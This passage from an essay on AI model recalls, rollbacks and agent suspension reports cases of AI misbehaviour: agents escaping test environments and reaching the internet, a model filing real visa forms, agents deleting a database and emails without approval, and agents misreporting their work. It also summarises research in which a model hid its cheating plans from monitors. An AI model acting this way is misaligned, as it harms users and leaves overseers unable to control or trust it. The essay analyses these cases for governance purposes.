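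The update passed OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured flattery. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but this was poor evidence because measuring what users like has the same weakness as a reward signal based on their ratings. Some expert testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the test and trial results and released it.

By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation, which reduced the flattery without changing the model. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, which is less than the 12 days Waymo took just to install its school-bus update, but still a long time when hundreds of millions of people are using the faulty version.

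No regulator had ordered the rollback. OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good. The second promise matters more, because a test only catches faults that someone has already thought of.

### Grok's image restrictions

In January 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, restricted a feature of its chatbot Grok instead of withdrawing the model. Users of the social network X had been getting Grok to produce sexualised pictures of real people, including children. The company first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, so fewer people could misuse the feature, but Grok would still produce the same pictures for those who paid. Days later, X announced it had blocked Grok from editing pictures to put real people in revealing clothing.

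Reuters reporters then tested Grok and found that it still produced sexualised pictures, even after they told it that the people shown did not consent. Restricting a feature is quick partly because the developer doesn't have to retrain the model, but someone still has to test whether the restriction works. Outsiders did some of that testing after the company announced its remedy, as with Tesla's Autopilot recall.

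### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these responses compulsory for providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Withdrawal stops the system from reaching new customers, while a recall also takes it out of service for existing ones. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

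Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider normally has 15 days after learning of the incident, but only 10 for a death and 2 for disrupted infrastructure. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could hinder a later investigation. A provider that wants to repair the fault immediately should therefore keep a copy of the faulty version that can still be run.

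The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must then report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

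Amendments known as the AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed most duties for high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amendments also expanded the AI Office's enforcement role, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
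| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement powers for market surveillance authorities, and the Commission's powers over general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems built into other products |

The duty to report incidents involving high-risk systems depends on the same classification, so in practice it should start on the last two dates. Enforcement also depends on national governments, because each must set up its authority before it can act, as the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026) points out. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains that the December 2026 bans cover both supplying and using the prohibited systems. A company whose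 chatbot works as Grok did in January can therefore no longer treat the restriction as a matter of its own policy.

Many failures will fall outside the reporting duties. Flattery, for example, would count as a serious incident only if someone could link it to serious harm. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026 and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify EU authorities, but reporting doesn't guarantee a thorough investigation. EU rules don't require an independent one, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

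### The limits of recalling a model

A developer can change every copy of a model only if it controls the computers that run them. When it releases a model's weights, the trained numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone can download and keep them. After the GPT-4o rollback, Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute said that OpenAI couldn't have rolled back an open-source model. The developer can publish a corrected version and ask hosting sites to remove the old one, but unlike a carmaker, it has no list of owners. It also doesn't know how many copies exist, so it can't calculate what share have been corrected. People who have the weights can also retrain the model and remove the developer's safeguards. An authority that relies on recalling such models will usually act too late, so it has to rely more on testing before release.

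Customers who rent a model can also miss a repair. Developers often let businesses stay on a dated version of a model, so that products the businesses have tested don't change without warning. Repairing only the newest version leaves those businesses with the fault, but moving everyone at once may break products that worked. A sensible compromise is to set a date for retiring each faulty version, with months of notice for a minor fault and hours for a dangerous one.

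Withdrawal can also upset individual users. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. After many paying users complained, it restored the model for them within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Some of those users relied on the model emotionally, which makes withdrawal harder but could also be a reason for it.

Retraining has the least predictable side effects. In *Nature* in January 2026, Betley and colleagues reported training GPT-4o on 6,000 code examples with undisclosed security flaws. The retrained model gave harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. Nobody would choose that training as a repair, but the experiment shows that seemingly unrelated behaviours can depend on the same model parameters. This can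 also make repairs easier, as OpenAI researchers found in 2025 when a few hundred good examples were enough to restore a model that had gone wrong in this way.

Two studies of attempted repairs are closer to what a developer would face. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported training the model o3 to avoid covert actions such as hiding its mistakes. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the retrained model also wrote more often in its reasoning that it was being tested, so the researchers couldn't rule out that it behaved better partly because it recognised the tests. Earlier that year, other OpenAI researchers had penalised a model whenever its written reasoning contained a plan to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer wrote down the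 plans, which investigators would have used to find the fault.

These results are a good reason to check a retrained model on behaviour far from the original fault, and to prefer a rollback while that work is under way. They don't show how often an ordinary repair goes wrong, because researchers chose these cases to look for problems.

### Treating an agent as an insider

An employer that suspects an employee of serious misconduct often suspends their access before investigating. Companies can do the same with an AI agent by cancelling its passwords, stopping its running tasks and keeping its logs. In October 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued that companies should prepare to do this with every advanced model they use. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants companies to treat models as insider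 risks, like any capable person with access to important systems who might make a mistake or come under an attacker's control. He stressed that this does not mean the models are malicious.

Nadella wants the controls outside the model because engineers can't trace a model's behaviour to particular weights or training data. The company using the model would decide what it can access, and an authorised person could stop it mid-task. Every meaningful action would leave a record that people can read and nobody can alter. No model would check its own work, and the company would tell those affected when something fails. Nadella also wants models to show their reasoning, but does not consider this enough, because no one knows how to make a model's explanation of its own behaviour reliably accurate.

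Treating AI agents as insider risks borrows the language of misconduct, but the controls would make sense for a dangerous machine too. They don't require anyone to decide whether the agent is to blame, and most apply before anything has gone wrong. The comparison with employees adds the idea that each agent should be separately identifiable. *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026) reports that Nadella said in November that every agent needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail. If ten agents share one password, the logs can't show which of them deleted a file, and cancelling the password stops all ten.

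The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA give similar advice to companies that train and test powerful agents in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The ten voluntary practices include giving an agent only the access its task requires, sending its network traffic through a monitored gateway and building a way to stop it quickly. The agencies define an incident as a significant action that nobody instructed and that breaks the operator's rules or controls, so identifying one doesn't require knowing what the agent intended. If an attacker hid an instruction in an email and the agent obeyed it, the agencies would count the action as instructed and look for the main cause elsewhere.

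*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an incident that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. A model in testing was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them. An employee who did this would face questions about motive, but for the model it is more useful to know that the test gave it access to the live internet and that it filed applications in two separate months. The White House's AI task force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and it put a defence official in charge of designing a reporting process.

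Unlike Nadella's external controls, Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models is meant to shape their behaviour directly. According to a September 2026 report in THE Journal, the code ranks human control above finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. The two approaches work well together, since external controls limit the damage if training fails, and a well-trained model is less likely to try to get around the controls.

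OpenAI has described how it applies external controls to its own models. In August, it paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run as a precaution during repairs, after an unreleased model had reached outside systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI gave a fuller account that November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which is summarised in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. OpenAI's monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It also delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its own safety standards. A model must now pass one review before employees use it outside research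 and another before the public does.

OpenAI halted a whole class of models, as a company would for a suspected defect, and closed the security gap before resuming. If it had thought only one copy was rogue, it could have stopped that copy and kept the others running. California has since treated the matter as misconduct by the company itself. According to EconoTimes, the state sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped test environments, but it is seeking a court order requiring safeguards.

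An emergency stop can come too late to prevent serious damage. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also if the system itself fails. An agent deleting 200 records a second would delete 7,000 more in those 35 seconds. If monitors took two minutes to raise an alert and a person took three minutes to decide, the total would be 67,000. A single command can erase a whole database in less than a second. A company therefore needs a safeguard before any irreversible action takes effect, such as human approval or a delay during which deleted data can be recovered.

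### An agent that deletes a customer's records

In July 2025 a coding agent run by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. The agent then wrongly told him he couldn't restore the data. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but wait for her approval. It began deleting emails anyway. Yue thought it had lost her instruction when its software shortened a long conversation to save space.

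Suppose a furniture shop uses an agent to merge duplicate entries in its customer database. The user is the shop's manager. The operator is a software company that runs the agent for the shop, and a separate developer trained the model. The manager tells the agent not to delete anything without her approval. Two hours later it deletes 8,000 of the 20,000 customer records.

The operator should first revoke the agent's permission to change the database and do the same for every other agent doing this job, since they may share the fault. It should save the logs, the agent's memory and the exact model version. Then it can restore the records from a backup and use the shop's order history to recover whatever changed after the backup. People should check the result themselves. Any detailed apology from the agent is weak evidence of what went wrong, because it is more text from the same model.

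Next, engineers replay the task on a copy of the database. The results below are invented, with 1,000 runs for each row.

| Set-up | Runs that delete records without approval |
|---|---|
| As it was on the day | 300 |
| The manager's instruction stays in view throughout | 30 |
| The same, in another operator's agent with the same model | 28 |
| The same, with a different developer's model | 2 |
| The agent has no permission to delete | 0 |

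Most of the fault lies in the operator's settings. The operator's software had shortened the conversation and dropped the manager's instruction. Keeping that instruction would prevent 90% of the unauthorised deletions, and the operator could have prevented all of them by removing a permission that the agent didn't need for merging. The remaining 3% occurs with both operators and almost disappears with another model, so it comes from the shared policy and the developer should repair it.

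The developer has more reason to worry about that 3% than the shop does. If operators together run 10,000 similar jobs a day with permission to delete, the model will delete records without approval in about 300 of those jobs. The developer should warn all operators immediately, because retraining will take time and each operator can remove the permission that day.

If the manager had later written "just finish it and stop asking me", she would bear some responsibility, because the agent could reasonably have treated this as approval. Even then, the operator should have made the agent ask again before deleting 40% of a customer database.

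| Where the cause lies | Who acts first | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| The user's instructions | User, with help from the operator | Correct the instruction and require confirmation for large deletions |
| The operator's settings | Operator | Suspend the permission, repair the settings and check its other customers |
| The shared policy | Developer | Warn every operator, offer an earlier version and test a retrained one |
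| An attacker's hidden instruction | Operator and developer | Block that route and test whether other agents obey the same trick |

This division covers who should repair what, but who pays will depend mostly on their contracts, because the shop's loss is financial. Gabison and Xian discuss the economic argument for placing liability on whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply. That is often the developer, since users can't easily find or repair a defect in an agent. In this example it is the operator, which could have prevented every deletion by changing one setting. Gabison and Xian also note that developers may resist open-ended liability because they can't foresee how customers will use their agents. A contract could reflect both points by making the operator pay for losses caused by excessive permissions and the developer pay for failures under settings it has approved.

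Suspending the agent would have achieved very little on its own, because a replacement with the same settings would also delete records without approval in about 30% of runs.

### When one agent is a meaningful offender

Suspension does more when the agent differs from its copies in a lasting way. One can add memory to the earlier equation and write

a = π(s, m; θ)

where m is whatever the agent has stored from previous work. Two agents with the same trained numbers, θ, and different memories may respond differently to the same situation, s, and go on doing so for months.

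Some agents can already change themselves in this way. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave six agents their own email accounts, long-term memory and wide control over a computer, and had 20 researchers try to break them for two weeks. The agents could edit the files containing their operating instructions, which the software fed to the model at every turn. One agent, trying to protect a secret, disabled its email program because it had no tool for deleting a message, and never reliably confirmed that the secret was gone. In several other cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when it hadn't. Because the researchers were looking for failures, the study can't show how often these would occur in ordinary use.

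Shapira and colleagues distinguish an agent's owner, who sets its permissions and instructions, from the provider of the model. Both influence what the agent does. An agent that edits its own instructions also influences its own behaviour, but the owner still bears responsibility because they decided to allow the edits.

Engineers can test whether an agent's history explains its behaviour by erasing its memory, or by giving that memory to a new copy. Suppose an agent that has worked for a company for six months deletes records without approval in 600 of 1,000 replays. With its memory erased, the figure falls to 30. A new copy given the old agent's memory does it in 590. The fault lies in the memory, perhaps in a note saying that the manager always approves deletions. It makes sense to suspend this agent and leave the others working. Erasing or correcting the note would fix the agent, and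 searching for similar notes elsewhere would show whether other agents had the same problem.

The same experiment shows that this individuality is fragile. Copying the memory into another agent creates a second offender within seconds, and erasing the original removes the first. An employee's history is harder to copy or erase. An agent would be more like an individual if it had valuable memory that nobody was allowed to copy or edit, but those restrictions would also make it harder to repair.

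Separate training creates a more lasting difference because it changes θ. If the furniture shop's software company trains its own version of the model on its customers' records, that version can have faults that the original lacks. The company may run 500 copies of it, so any suspension should cover all of them, and an authority should treat the version's errors as a product defect limited to one operator.

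It therefore makes sense to suspend a single agent if replays show that its own memory or training caused the act, other copies don't share that cause, and it will keep the same identity and history afterwards. The agent still can't compensate anyone, and Kolt doubts that the usual enforcement methods will work on agents. But an operator could correct its memory and then put it on a form of probation, in which it could only propose deletions and a person would review each one. If it went through 300 independent cases without proposing a wrong deletion, the operator could be 95% confident that its error rate was below about 1%. The operator would have to restart the count after a new model version or a substantial change to the agent's memory.
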